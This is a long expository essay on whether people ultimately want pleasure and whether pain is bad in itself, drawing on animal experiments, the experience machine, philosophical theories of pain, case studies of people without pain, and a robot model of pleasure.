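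Some evidence from people is similar. In a 1991 study by Richard Lamb and colleagues, former heroin users pressed a lever for injections. They kept pressing for a dose of morphine so low that they rated its effects no differently from a placebo's, but they didn't keep pressing for the placebo. Garson describes patients with Parkinson's disease who compulsively seek more of the drug L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, even though they don't greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't.

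Garson rejects motivational hedonism, but he disagrees with philosophers who think these results refute it. Hedonists say that people want things because they *expect* pleasure, and people can expect pleasure without getting it. To refute hedonism, we would need to find someone who strongly wanted something while believing it would bring no pleasure. Berridge told Garson that he knew of no well-documented case. Experimenters can separate two brain processes in rats, but this doesn't show that the corresponding states ever separate completely in people.

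Another difficulty is that "wanting" may not be a desire in the philosophers' sense. A former smoker may feel a strong pull when she smells a cigarette, without thinking that smoking would serve any of her aims. A hedonist about ultimate desires can set such pulls aside, as Shenhav does with reflexes and some habits in the affective gradient hypothesis. But these pulls are a problem for Bentham's stronger claim that pleasure and pain govern everything people do.

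### Rats that have to taste the food first

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied something closer to ordinary desires by giving rats a choice of actions and then changing how much they needed the results. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food while full presses harder when hungry only if it has already eaten that food while hungry. Similarly, a rat that has learned to press while hungry keeps up its old rate when full until it has tried the food in that state. The experimenters stop delivering food during the test, so the rat can rely only on what it learned earlier.

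*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which hungry rats could press a lever for sugar-water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Sugar-water was now the obvious choice, but only rats that had drunk it while thirsty behaved as if they knew this. Dickinson and Balleine call this process "incentive learning".

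This seems to contradict the Dead Sea salt experiment, as the essay points out, because the salt-deprived rats changed their behaviour before they had tasted anything. The results may differ because the experiments tested different processes. In the salt experiment, the lever was a cue that the rats approached, and pressing it didn't produce the salt. In the sugar-water experiment, the rats had to choose an action for its result. A bodily need may immediately change how strongly a cue attracts an animal, but change the value of a goal only after the animal has felt the difference.

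Dickinson's hedonic interface theory explains why feelings would have this job. Garson describes it as a theory of two "psychologies". One consists of reflexes, habits and conditioned associations, and reflects the body's needs fairly well. The other represents goals and how to achieve them, so it can produce goals that are bad for the animal. Pleasure and pain connect the two. When the body responds well or badly to something the animal has pursued, the animal feels pleasure or pain, which raises or lowers the value it places on that goal.

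In the experiment that Garson uses to illustrate this, a rat drinks sugar-water and becomes nauseous hours later. Its body now associates the taste with sickness, but the rat still represents sugar-water as desirable and goes after it. The next sip makes it feel sick at once, and it quickly loses interest. In 1995, Balleine and colleagues tested whether the nausea was responsible. They used two drinks that had both been followed by illness, and gave rats an anti-sickness drug before they tasted one of them again. The rats later worked harder for that drink than for the other, which they had tasted again without the drug. Feeling sick when they tasted a drink again, rather than having been ill after it earlier, seems to have lowered its value.

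A later experiment complicates the theory. Kate Wassum, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to seek sugar while full, then let them taste it while hungry. They judged the rats' "liking" for the sugar by how they licked. When the experimenters blocked opioid receptors in some parts of the brain, the rats showed no extra "liking" but still learned to work harder for the sugar. When they blocked the receptors in part of the amygdala instead, the rats showed extra "liking" but didn't learn to work harder. If licking measures pleasure, something other than pleasure raised the sugar's value. Dickinson could reply that licking is an imperfect measure of what a rat feels.

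Even if the hedonic interface theory is right, the rat could want either sugar-water or the pleasure of drinking it. Dickinson thinks animals typically want things such as food and water. But a hedonist can say that the rat wants pleasure and has to drink sugar-water while thirsty to discover how pleasant it is. Both views predict that the rat will press more only after that drink, so the experiments can't show which is right.

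### What imagined pleasure is about

In *Human Motives*, Carruthers argues that the science of affect seems at first to strongly support hedonism. If people decide by how they feel about the options they imagine, as he and Shenhav both think, they can use those feelings to compare very different options. A woman deciding whether to visit her sick uncle or go to a concert will feel something about each, and those feelings will influence her choice even if she is thinking only about her uncle.

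Carolyn Morillo and Aaron Smuts have held that pleasure is a quality of experience that attracts people in itself. If so, it would seem that pleasure attracts the woman to each option, and that she will visit her uncle only because that prospect contains more of it. People's apparently unselfish choices would then fit hedonism.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers accepts that conscious pleasure has a subtle feel but denies that pleasure consists of this feel. He points out that sugar and fat in the gut trigger reward signals to the brain that people don't consciously experience. He thinks that pleasure, whether conscious or not, represents adaptive value, which is roughly how good something is for the animal's survival and reproduction. Someone feeling pleasure doesn't think about adaptive value, any more than someone who sees a red tomato thinks about wavelengths of light. But pleasure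 still carries information about adaptive value, and this information can be inaccurate, as it often is with sweets.

If Carruthers is right, the woman's pleasure at the thought of her uncle's smile is part of how she represents the visit as worth making. She needn't be hoping to get pleasure from the visit. Similarly, seeing a tomato as ripe may make someone pick it, though she wants a ripe tomato, not an experience of ripeness.

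Carruthers also reverses the attitude accounts of pleasure, on which a sensation is pleasant because the person wants it. He thinks desire depends on pleasure, because to desire something is to represent it in a way that includes pleasure. He says that a man who finishes a tedious job may enjoy having finished, but doesn't usually want that moment to continue or want another such job. So for Carruthers, unlike Heathwood, it isn't true by definition that people want pleasures for their own sake.

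Carruthers writes that the imagined events become, "in effect", representations of future pleasant events. A hedonist could reply that the woman then seems to be choosing the more pleasant future, as hedonists say people do. To answer this, Carruthers has to say that the pleasure is the woman's way of evaluating the visit and not a feature of the visit that she wants.

We might tell these apart by seeing what people do when they learn that a pleasure is misleading. Suppose the woman feels thrilled about investing her savings in a friend's restaurant, then learns that someone put a stimulant in her coffee. She will discount her excitement if she treats it as information about the restaurant, but she has no reason to if she only wants pleasant prospects. Most people would probably discount the feeling when deciding about their savings, though they might be happy to take the same drug at a party.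 This supports Carruthers's account of how feelings guide decisions, but it also suggests that people sometimes want the feeling itself.

Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward proposed a rival account in 2019 that is more helpful to hedonists. On their view, a pleasant experience is a kind of command to have more of that very experience, not a description of anything as good. An unpleasant experience is a command to have less of that experience. The feeling would then direct people towards itself, not its cause. Carruthers rejects command theories because he thinks people need information about value to compare future options, and a command about a present experience doesn't obviously provide it.

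### Who would plug in?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick tried to separate feelings from everything else at once by imagining an "experience machine". People would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and the machine would give them whatever experiences they had chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they did.

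If people ultimately want only pleasure, and trust the experience machine to give them more of it, they should plug in. Dan Weijers found that 84% of the students he surveyed would refuse. But some gave reasons that a hedonist could share, such as fear that the machine would break down. Others mentioned people who depended on them, which suggests altruism but doesn't show that they cared about reality for its own sake.

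Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were also attached to the life they already had. In 2010, he published a study that reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine an official telling them that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real lives. What he told them about their real lives varied:

| Real life outside the machine | Chose to stay in the machine |
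|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No details | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If the students had cared above all about being in touch with reality, most of them should have wanted to leave in every case, but half didn't want to leave even to become rich artists. This suggests that many people refuse Nozick's offer because they don't want to lose their current lives. The results don't clearly support hedonism either. About half of the students who heard no details were willing to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about, and it is hard to see why they would expect it to feel better.

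Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people's choices also depend on the equipment. Only 29% of their participants would connect to the machine, but 53% would take a pill with similar effects on their experiences, and 89% would take a pill that instead improved how well they functioned. Some people may therefore refuse the machine because they dislike tanks and electrodes. But participants were much more willing to take the second pill than the first, which suggests that many people want to do well and not only to feel good.

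Sober and Wilson don't think the machine refutes hedonism. The thought of a life of illusion may upset people who are considering plugging in, while the thought of staying in the real world makes them feel better, so they could refuse for the sake of how they feel now. Lemos defends Nozick's argument against this reply. The reply is awkward for hedonists because it implies that people give up a lifetime of pleasure to avoid a few moments of discomfort. People who were good at pursuing pleasure would tolerate the discomfort, as they do at the dentist, and plug in.

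Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* argues that people care about reality because keeping track of it has generally made them happy. This may help value hedonists, who can say that the preference for reality is a useful habit and not a guide to what is good. It doesn't help motivational hedonists, because if people now want contact with reality even when it would make them less happy, they ultimately desire something other than pleasure, wherever that desire came from.

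Some philosophers avoid the problems with tanks and electrodes by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one illusory. Weijers objects that this makes the choice too easy, because reality is then a "freebie" that people can have without giving up any pleasure. Someone who thought reality had only a small chance of mattering would still choose the real life. This objection is serious if the question is how much reality is worth, but less serious if the question is whether people want anything besides feelings, since a person who wanted only feelings would have no reason to prefer either life.

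## Whether a message can be bad in itself

Even if people want their pain to stop for its own sake, that doesn't make pain bad in itself, any more than a miser's love of money makes money good in itself. Painkillers are a better test of whether pain is bad in itself, because they remove the feeling but leave the damage.

Martínez, in *Pain as Reasons*, imagines a student, Iris, who has had a toothache for hours. She has booked a dentist for the morning and can do nothing more for the tooth until then, so she takes a painkiller. The cavity is no smaller, but she feels much better. If her pain was only a report of damage, she has only stopped the report. Refusing to hear bad news is usually foolish, yet Iris seems to be acting sensibly.

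In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain (2017) answers that unpleasant pain is a bad state to be in. He thinks three things are bad for a person with an aching, rotten tooth: the damage, the anxiety and anger that the pain causes, and the unpleasantness itself. He accepts that pain is useful, but he thinks the unpleasantness would be bad even if it had no bad effects. It is hard to see how this could be true if pain is just a message.

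### A report or a command

Bain and Martínez both think that how an experience feels depends on its content. Seeing a ripe tomato, for example, feels the way it does because the experience represents the tomato as red. The two philosophers disagree about which kind of content makes pain unpleasant.

Bain, Brian Cutter and Michael Tye are evaluativists. They hold that the cook's pain represents damage in her fingertips, and that it is unpleasant because it also represents that damage, rather than the feeling itself, as bad for her.

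Martínez and Colin Klein are imperativists, who think pain is unpleasant because it is a kind of command. For Martínez, the command is roughly "see to it that this damage does not exist". A command can't be true or false, but it can make someone act, so imperativists have a ready explanation of why pain motivates people.

Philosophers who think unpleasantness is a command disagree about what the command concerns. Martínez thinks it concerns the body. Klein thinks a pain's unpleasantness is a command not to have some other mental state. Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, and Jonathan Birch, whom Mikhalevich quotes, think the command concerns the unpleasant experience itself.

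In *Imperative Transparency*, Martínez (2021) argues, partly from introspection, that pain is a command about the body rather than about the pain itself. Someone who attends to a headache, he says, finds only her head and an urge to do something about it. He also compares a state that commands its own end to a machine that Marvin Minsky invented and Claude Shannon built, which only switched itself off. Such a state would have helped an animal's ancestors only if ending it also protected their bodies, so Martínez concludes that the command is about protecting the body. This follows only if a command's content depends on its biological function, and he allows that his opponents might develop a different theory of content.

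### Killing the messenger

According to Plutarch, King Tigranes cut off the head of the first messenger who told him that his enemy Lucullus was approaching. Jacobson (2013), in *Killing the messenger*, argues that if pain only represents the state of the body, taking a painkiller is similarly unreasonable. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It can be reasonable to take a painkiller just to stop a pain from hurting, knowing that this won't repair any damage.
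2. If the hurting is only a representation of damage, the painkiller removes the representation and leaves the damage.
3. Removing a representation in this way is reasonable only if the representation is bad in itself or has bad effects.
4. A representation of something bad isn't bad in itself.
5. So if the hurting is only a representation, it is reasonable to remove it only because of its effects.

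Someone might take a painkiller just to stop the hurting, not because of the pain's effects. If that is reasonable, the hurting must be more than a representation.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Suppose a woman correctly believes that she is seriously ill. The illness is bad for her, and the belief may keep her awake, but the belief doesn't seem to be bad in itself. *Mental painkillers and reasons for pain* (2018) mentions Saul Kripke's example of yellow objects that kill anyone who looks at them. Seeing yellow would then be fatal, but the experience still wouldn't be bad in itself.

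Imperativists have a similar problem, because being told to do something isn't bad in itself either. Bain imagines that an evil genius has rewired someone so that gentle caresses cause agony and real injuries don't hurt. If the agony is only a mistaken order to stop the caresses, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't ignore it.

### Pain as spam

Martínez replies that pain is often like spam. Iris has already done what she can about her tooth, but the pain keeps drawing her attention and stops her from doing anything else. He models this mathematically by treating each of her plans, urges and pains as a ranking of possible outcomes. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of outcomes they order differently. Each distance is multiplied by a weight, and Iris acts on the ranking with the smallest total distance from all the others. She has little control over the weight of a pain.

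Suppose these are her rankings, with invented weights:

| State | Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Toothache | 0.6 | Treat the tooth now, sleep, study |
| Plan to study all night | 0.3 | Study, sleep, treat the tooth now |
| Sleepiness | 0.1 | Sleep, study, treat the tooth now |

The first ranking has a total of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the second has a total of 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. No other ranking has a total below 1.1, so treating the tooth stays at the top even though Iris can't do it until morning. A painkiller removes the first row, which moves studying to the top.

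Martínez compares Iris to doctors who turn off a computer system because it gives them too many useless warnings. He treats pain during surgery, pain from damaged nerves, and the agony in Bain's example the same way. In all these cases, the command is useless to the person and interferes with everything else she wants to do. On this account, pain's effects make it reasonable to take painkillers, so Martínez doesn't have to say that the feeling is bad in itself. He denies that it is reasonable to suppress a pain whose command is still worth following.

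Barlassina and Khan Hayward object that people often take painkillers straight away, before finding out whether they can do anything about the damage. Martínez replies that people avoid many experiences just as quickly. People with a phobia of spiders, for instance, spend less time than others looking at pictures of spiders, but nobody concludes that seeing a spider is a command to stop seeing it. He also cites research which found that some people confront their pain and others avoid it, and that those who avoid it tend to do worse.

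This shows that people can avoid an experience without obeying a self-directed command. But someone with a phobia of spiders probably looks away because looking at them feels horrible, so the comparison gives no reason to think that unpleasantness matters only for its effects.

Bain objects more directly that an urge not to step on the cracks in the pavement can also interfere with someone's plans, as can a pleasure, but neither seems bad in the way that pain is. He also argues that someone who cries "I can't stand this" during a few seconds of torture isn't complaining about the order of her priorities.

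Bain also describes an old man called Stan, who is calmly expecting a painless death within minutes. Stan is walking barefoot on a beach, waiting for the sun to set. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone and feels a brief, intense pain. He isn't injured or upset, but the pain distracts him and he misses the end of the sunset. In the other version, a rustle in the bushes distracts him just as much. Bain thinks the first version is slightly worse for Stan, although the pain and the rustle have equally bad effects.

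Martínez could call the pain spam, because there was no damage to deal with. But the rustle was just as useless and distracting, so he would have to say the two versions are equally bad. That is hard to believe, and most people would choose the rustle.

It also doesn't help to say that pain is bad because it causes anxiety and anger. These emotions seem to be bad largely because they are unpleasant, so we would still have to explain why unpleasantness is bad. And people in pain worry that it will get worse, which would be odd if pain were bad only because it caused worry.

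Treating pain as a self-directed command makes it easier to explain why people take painkillers. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* gives the example of someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps down milk, though he knows the pepper hasn't damaged his mouth. If the experience is a command to have less of that experience, he is obeying it. This explains his motive but doesn't show that he has a good reason to drink the milk, since people can have urges they would do better to resist. According to Carruthers in *On Valence*, Klein says explicitly that he has no theory of what makes pain bad.

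### Bad because unwanted, or bad to perceive

Cutter and Tye think it is reasonable for Iris to take the painkiller because she doesn't want to feel unpleasant pain. As Bain explains their view, if someone wants something not to happen, and wants this for its own sake, it is bad for her if it happens. The content of Iris's pain makes it unpleasant, and her desire not to feel it makes it bad. Cutter and Tye can therefore accept that most representations of bad things are harmless, because people don't usually mind having them.

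This differs from attitude accounts such as Heathwood's, on which the desire makes the sensation unpleasant. Bain has a separate objection to those accounts. Suppose someone in agony cries out for the pain to stop, and a doctor gives her morphine that removes the unpleasantness but leaves the sensation. She would feel she had got what she asked for. If the doctor instead replaced the pain with an equally unpleasant itch, she would feel he had misunderstood her. She wanted to get rid of the unpleasantness, which suggests that her desire was a response to it and did not create it.

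Bain argues against Cutter and Tye by imagining two people in intense, unpleasant pain. Coolman doesn't mind the unpleasantness at all, and Strangelove wants it for its own sake. Cutter and Tye have to say that the unpleasantness isn't bad in itself for Coolman and is good for Strangelove. Bain thinks it is bad for both of them, and that their attitudes to it are irrational.

Cutter and Tye reply that Coolman's and Strangelove's minds aren't working properly, but that the fault isn't in their reasoning. Healthy minds spontaneously form a desire to avoid unpleasantness, because that desire helped our ancestors avoid harm. This is a fair reply, since few people have clear intuitions about anyone as strange as Coolman. Babies are a more serious problem. They may be unable to think about their own experiences, in which case they can't want an experience to stop, but their pain still seems bad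 for them. Cutter and Tye would have to argue that the desire is so simple that even a newborn can have it.

Boswell (2016), in *Making sense of unpleasantness*, distinguishes why an unpleasant sensation is bad from how we know that it is. He suggests that when people attend to a pain, they direct their distress at the pain itself, and this distress represents the pain as bad. This may explain how Iris comes to object to the feeling as well as the cavity. But her distress could misrepresent the pain, so it doesn't establish that the pain is bad.

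Bain prefers to reject the fourth premise of the messenger argument for perception but keep it for beliefs and testimony. He argues that unpleasantness is bad in itself and consists in perceiving damage as bad for oneself, so perceiving damage this way must be bad in itself. A belief with the same content needn't be bad, just as judging that a tomato is red doesn't feel like seeing a red tomato. A person in pain seems to encounter the badness of her injury directly, whereas a patient reading a diagnosis only learns about it. Bain adds that imagining a pain needn't be unpleasant. There are also signs that pain isn't unpleasant for people with depersonalisation, a condition in which they feel detached from their bodies. The person doesn't seem to encounter an injury in either case.

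The argument is valid, but it starts from the claim that unpleasantness is bad in itself, which defenders of the signal view deny. *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* treats that claim as an assumption of evaluativism. Bain admits that he hasn't explained why it is bad to perceive one's injuries as bad, though he points out that his opponents haven't explained their basic claims about value either. He shows how pain could be both a message and bad in itself, but his evidence that it is bad comes from cases like Stan's.

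The replies differ in how much importance they give to the feeling:

| Reply | Why taking the painkiller is reasonable | Does the feeling itself matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez | The pain interferes with other goals | Only through its effects |
| Cutter and Tye | The person doesn't want to feel it | Yes, because she doesn't want it |
| Bain | Perceiving damage as bad is itself bad | Yes, whatever she wants |

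### Debunking the belief that pain is bad

Bain's cases depend on the belief that pain is bad, and evolution may explain why people have that belief. A debunking argument explains a belief without assuming that it is true. If a man learns that a hypnotist made him believe his neighbour is a thief, he should give up the belief unless he has other evidence, even though it may still be true.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, describes an exchange that began with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They think evolution debunks many moral beliefs, such as the belief that incest between consenting adult siblings is wrong, but not the belief that everyone's good matters equally. They argue that this belief would have made our ancestors spend time and resources on strangers, so selection can't have favoured it for its usefulness. They think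 people discovered it by reasoning, an ability that evolved because it solved other problems. They conclude that we should maximise everyone's well-being.

Guy Kahane replies that this is no help unless we know what well-being is. He says the beliefs that pleasure is good for us and pain is bad for us are among the easiest to explain by evolution. If debunking removes them, utilitarians will know that everyone's good matters equally but have no idea what to promote. The only remaining beliefs about well-being might be strange ones, such as that it consists in ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths. Kahane therefore thinks that utilitarians shouldn't use debunking arguments. His point is also a problem for Sinhababu, who uses such arguments to discredit hedonism's rivals.

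Kahane relies on Sharon Street for the evolutionary explanation. She asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, and which would therefore have left few descendants. Bramble replies that this explains why animals hate pain, but not why anyone believes that pain is bad. An animal that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid it, so the belief would add little. The belief might even do harm by making the animal focus on immediate relief at the expense of its offspring.

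Kahane could say instead that selection favoured hatred of pain, with the belief as a by-product. Bramble accepts that this argument would be better, but he questions whether hatred of pain evolved because it was useful. Perhaps early animals already hated pain before injuries caused it. When mutations made injury painful for some animals, they avoided it and left more offspring. On this account, selection explains why injuries hurt, but not why animals hate pain. Bramble suggests that they hated it because it was bad for them, and that even simple creatures could somehow detect this.

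Bramble also considers the possibility that pain and the hatred of it evolved together. Animals could more easily evolve hatred of one feeling that many kinds of threat can cause than a separate aversion to each threat. He concedes that this would debunk the belief that pain is bad. But he finds it implausible, because any feeling could then have served the same purpose, whereas pain seems to be *worth* hating.

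This last argument appeals to direct acquaintance with pain. The cook at the tap feels the burn for herself, so she isn't relying on an inherited opinion. Selection may explain why she can feel it, but it also explains why she can see tigers, and that doesn't make her eyesight unreliable. Kahane can answer that any creature that evolved to hate a feeling would probably think the feeling was worth hating, whether or not it was. The cook can tell how the burn feels, but the dispute is about whether feeling that way is bad. Introspective arguments for hedonism have the same difficulty.

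Bramble's history of pain is also speculative, since he gives no biological evidence that animals hated pain before injuries caused it. If being hated is part of what makes pain unpleasant, pain couldn't have been unpleasant before animals hated it. Still, he shows that debunking the belief is harder than Kahane suggests.

Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't help the signal view much. It would remove a reason to believe that pain is bad in itself without showing that it isn't, so LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield's error theory would still need other support. And if being useful to our ancestors discredits the belief that pain is bad, it seems to discredit the belief that injury and illness are bad too, since that belief was surely at least as useful. But the signal view needs injury to be bad to explain why a warning about it matters.

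### What would make a signal bad in itself

Even if pain evolved as a signal, it could be bad in itself. Its badness could be a by-product, or it could be what makes the signal work. In both cases, the badness would have to lie in how pain feels.

If a pain were bad in itself, its badness couldn't depend on whether its message is true. Bain imagines God healing an injury but leaving the pain exactly as it was, and the pain seems no less bad for the person. The badness couldn't depend on the pain's effects either, and Stan's case suggests that it doesn't. It also couldn't depend on the person's desires, so pain would have to be bad even for Coolman. If Cutter and Tye are right about him, a pain can be bad apart from its effects, but its badness comes from the person not wanting it. In Korsgaard's terms, that badness would be extrinsic.

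The signal would also have to be conscious. Mikhalevich explains that valence is always conscious if it is by nature a felt quality, but can occur without consciousness if it is a representation of value, as Carruthers thinks. On Carruthers's view, an animal could have a negative signal about an injury, and limp because of it, without feeling anything. Because the signal wouldn't hurt, it couldn't be bad in the way the cook's burn seems to be.

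## Whether other information could guide an agent as feelings do

If an unfelt signal can make an animal limp, we might wonder why anything has to hurt. In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, Captain Yossarian complains that God could have used a doorbell to warn people of danger. Vacchablogga's *The evolution of pain* (2020) turns his complaint into a question about evolution, and distinguishes the information pain provides about damage from the motive it provides to avoid that damage.

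A doorbell in place of pain would give the cook only bare information, which she could hear and still leave her hand on the hot stove. An unfelt drive would make her pull her hand away and check the dial for weeks, but she would feel nothing. People who have lost some or all of the experience of pain show how well bare information works. The evidence about unfelt drives comes from unconscious learning and robots.

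### Brand's artificial pain

Leprosy damages the nerves, and many patients lose fingers and toes. Doctors used to think that the disease made flesh rot. The surgeon Paul Brand watched patients walk on badly wounded feet and put their hands into live coals without flinching (Hektoen International, 2017). He began to suspect that the cause was everyday injuries they couldn't feel, which then became infected. The International Leprosy Association credits him with the idea that the loss of fingers and toes was preventable.

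Brand later worked at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, where he directed part of the research, according to the foreword to Brand (1993). His team spent years trying to build a substitute for pain. They fitted gloves and socks with pressure and heat sensors, which they connected to a device that warned the wearer of danger. The warning was at first a sound in the ear and later a flashing light.

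Patients ignored both. A man turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the alarm and carry on. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which summarises Brand's account, explains that stopping was immediately inconvenient, while the damage would come later. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that still had feeling, such as the armpit. Patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, then switched it back on.

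The patients knew what the warnings meant, just as some of Bechara's patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose them. The failure of the shocks is more surprising, because shocks hurt. It suggests that pain protects people partly because they can't easily turn it off.

But this wasn't a controlled experiment. The sensors wore out quickly, and people soon learn to ignore an unreliable alarm. The patients had also lived without pain for years and had work to finish. People who feel pain normally often work through it too.

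Later devices have done better with information alone. UCT News' *Dr Sudesh Sivarasu* describes a glove that records pressure during chores such as cooking, to show where ulcers are likely to develop. In 2019, Caroline Abbott and colleagues published a small randomised trial of a pressure-sensing insole for people whose feet were numb from diabetes. Some participants got smartwatch alerts when they needed to take pressure off a foot, and the others wore the same insoles without alerts. The group with alerts developed 4 ulcers and the other group 10, although the first group wore the insoles for more days in total. We can't tell from such a small trial how large the benefit is, but it suggests that people sometimes act on painless warnings. All the participants had had ulcers before, so they had good reason to take the alerts seriously.

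### People born without pain

Brand also treated a girl called Tanya, who was born unable to feel pain. When she burned or bit herself, she felt only a kind of tingling, which she rather enjoyed. As a toddler, she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. She stepped on nails without pulling them out, and walked on twisted ankles without limping. By age 11, she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

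Tanya had some information about her injuries, and it didn't protect her. But a toddler can't tell from a tingle that she is losing a finger. Injuring herself also got her what she wanted, since her parents gave in whenever she pretended to bite.

Many people born without pain don't feel even the tingling. In some of them, a mutation disables a channel that nerve cells need to send signals about damage. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman, in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (2021), note that people with reduced sensitivity to pain tend to do very badly, and think this strengthens the case that felt pain contributes something more than information. It doesn't if these people lack the information as well, because that lack could explain why they do badly.

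Another well-known patient, Miss C., bit off the tip of her tongue while eating and badly burned herself by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of a window. She also had severe damage to her knees, hips and spine, which her surgeon blamed on her failure to shift her weight when standing or to turn over in her sleep. Most people make these movements without noticing any pain or deciding to move. If the surgeon was right, some of what Miss C. lacked was closer to an unfelt drive than to a feeling.

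We also hear most about the worst cases, because those reach doctors. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, reported almost no pain after a hip replacement in her mid-sixties. Doctors then learned that she had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled burning flesh. She had come to a fair amount of harm, but far less than Tanya.

### Pain that doesn't bother anyone

People with pain asymbolia are a better test of whether information alone can guide behaviour, because they can still say what hurts and where. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who recognised pain but didn't pull away from it or seem upset. All six had damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside each side of the brain.

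Surgery can have a similar effect. Kolodny and colleagues describe patients who said, after an operation on the anterior cingulate cortex for severe chronic pain, that they still felt the pain but didn't mind it. In India, a woman who had had a lobotomy told Brand cheerfully that her pain was still agonising. Morphine can do the same if the patient takes it after the pain has started.

These people know that they are in pain but have little urge to do anything about it, so information about pain doesn't seem to be enough to motivate people. But the brain damage may have changed more than their pain. Berthier's patients also failed to react to threatening gestures or verbal threats. Colin Klein concludes that people with asymbolia have stopped caring about their bodies in general. If so, they wouldn't act on a doorbell either, but a healthy person still might. Lobotomies also tend to make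 people less worried and less active in general.

The opposite of asymbolia may also exist. In 1999, Markus Ploner and colleagues reported on a man who had lost normal sensation on one side of his body after a stroke. When they heated a spot on his affected arm enough, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in the arm, but he rejected words such as "burning" or even "slight pain". He had the urge to escape but almost no information about what to escape from. This is only one patient, but together with asymbolia, his case suggests that information about an injury and the urge to avoid it can each occur largely without the other.

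### Does the push have to be unpleasant?

Vacchablogga imagines a creature that feels only pleasure, but much more of it when its legs are healthy than when they are broken. If it compared the two, it would look after its legs. Similarly, in learning theory, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change an agent's best choices over a life of fixed length. For example, if an injury gives −5 and walking carefully gives −1, adding 10 to every reward makes these 5 and 9, and the best choices stay the same.

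Vacchablogga tentatively suggests that pain exists because early animals couldn't make such comparisons. A creature that felt mild pleasure despite a broken leg would have no immediate reason to change anything, whereas pain would give it one.

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella suggested that running across hot sand to reach water could have felt good, since it is the right thing to do. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* objects that the runner might be wrong about the water. If running felt good because it was part of his plan, he would keep enjoying it while his feet burned. On this account, pain is useful because it reflects the state of the body regardless of the runner's plan, and gives him a reason to abandon a bad plan for as long as he follows it.

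This is a plausible reason for an animal to have a signal that it can't dismiss. But a number could serve the same purpose in a robot that couldn't change it at will, so we would still have to explain why the animal feels the signal.

### Learning from cues nobody sees

One way to look for unfelt drives is to test whether people can learn from rewards without being aware of what they are learning about. In 2008, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues showed people symbols that were masked and flashed so briefly that people apparently couldn't see them. After each symbol, people chose whether to take a risk. With one symbol the risk won them £1, with another it lost them £1, and with a third it made no difference. They gradually made better choices, although they thought they were guessing.

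In 2021, Lina Skora and colleagues reported that people learned from symbols they could see but not from masked ones. In 2023, they published a replication of Pessiglione's experiment. With the original methods, people again seemed to learn unconsciously, but a separate check suggested that some participants could see the symbols. In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted the display for each person and asked after every trial whether anything had been visible. When they excluded the trials on which people reported seeing something, they found evidence that people had not learned.

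Other results suggest that people can learn from information they don't perceive. In 2020, Aurelio Cortese and colleagues had people choose between two actions while a scanner monitored their brains. The better action depended on a pattern in the person's own brain activity, which nobody can perceive. People still learned to choose it more often than chance within a couple of hundred trials. Perhaps people can learn unconsciously from some kinds of signal, and Skora's results reflect how weakly a masked symbol registers in the brain.

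None of these experiments tests whether learning needs feeling. The cues were hidden, but people in Pessiglione's and Skora's experiments could see whether they had won or lost, and could feel pleased about it. A direct test would need a reward that isn't felt. In a 2005 experiment, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed thirsty people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but reported no change in how they felt. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice genetically unable to taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar-water to water, apparently because of what the sugar did after they swallowed it. Both results are consistent with an unfelt drive, but the people may have had feelings too faint to report, and the mice may have felt pleasantly full.

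### A robot with artificial "pleasure"

With robots, we can at least be fairly confident about what is inside. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward*, gave a small humanoid robot two needs, for food and drink. Red balls were food and green balls were drink. Both deficits grew steadily, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. The strength of each motivation was:

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

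The cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball, or zero if the robot can't see one, and α controls how strongly the cue affects motivation. Suppose the robot is drinking, its thirst has fallen to 40, its hunger is 50, and it can't see any food. If the cue is 1 and α is 0.1, its thirst motivation is 44, so it leaves to look for food. If α is 0.6, its thirst motivation is 64, so it keeps drinking.

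In some runs α was fixed, and in others it rose and fell with a simulated hormone, which Lewis and Cañamero treat as a model of pleasure. The robot released the hormone when its situation started to improve, for example when it took a bite after a period without food. The extra hormone then halved every 3.3 seconds. The hormone therefore made the robot persist with whatever was currently helping it, without making it much more likely to chase every ball it saw.

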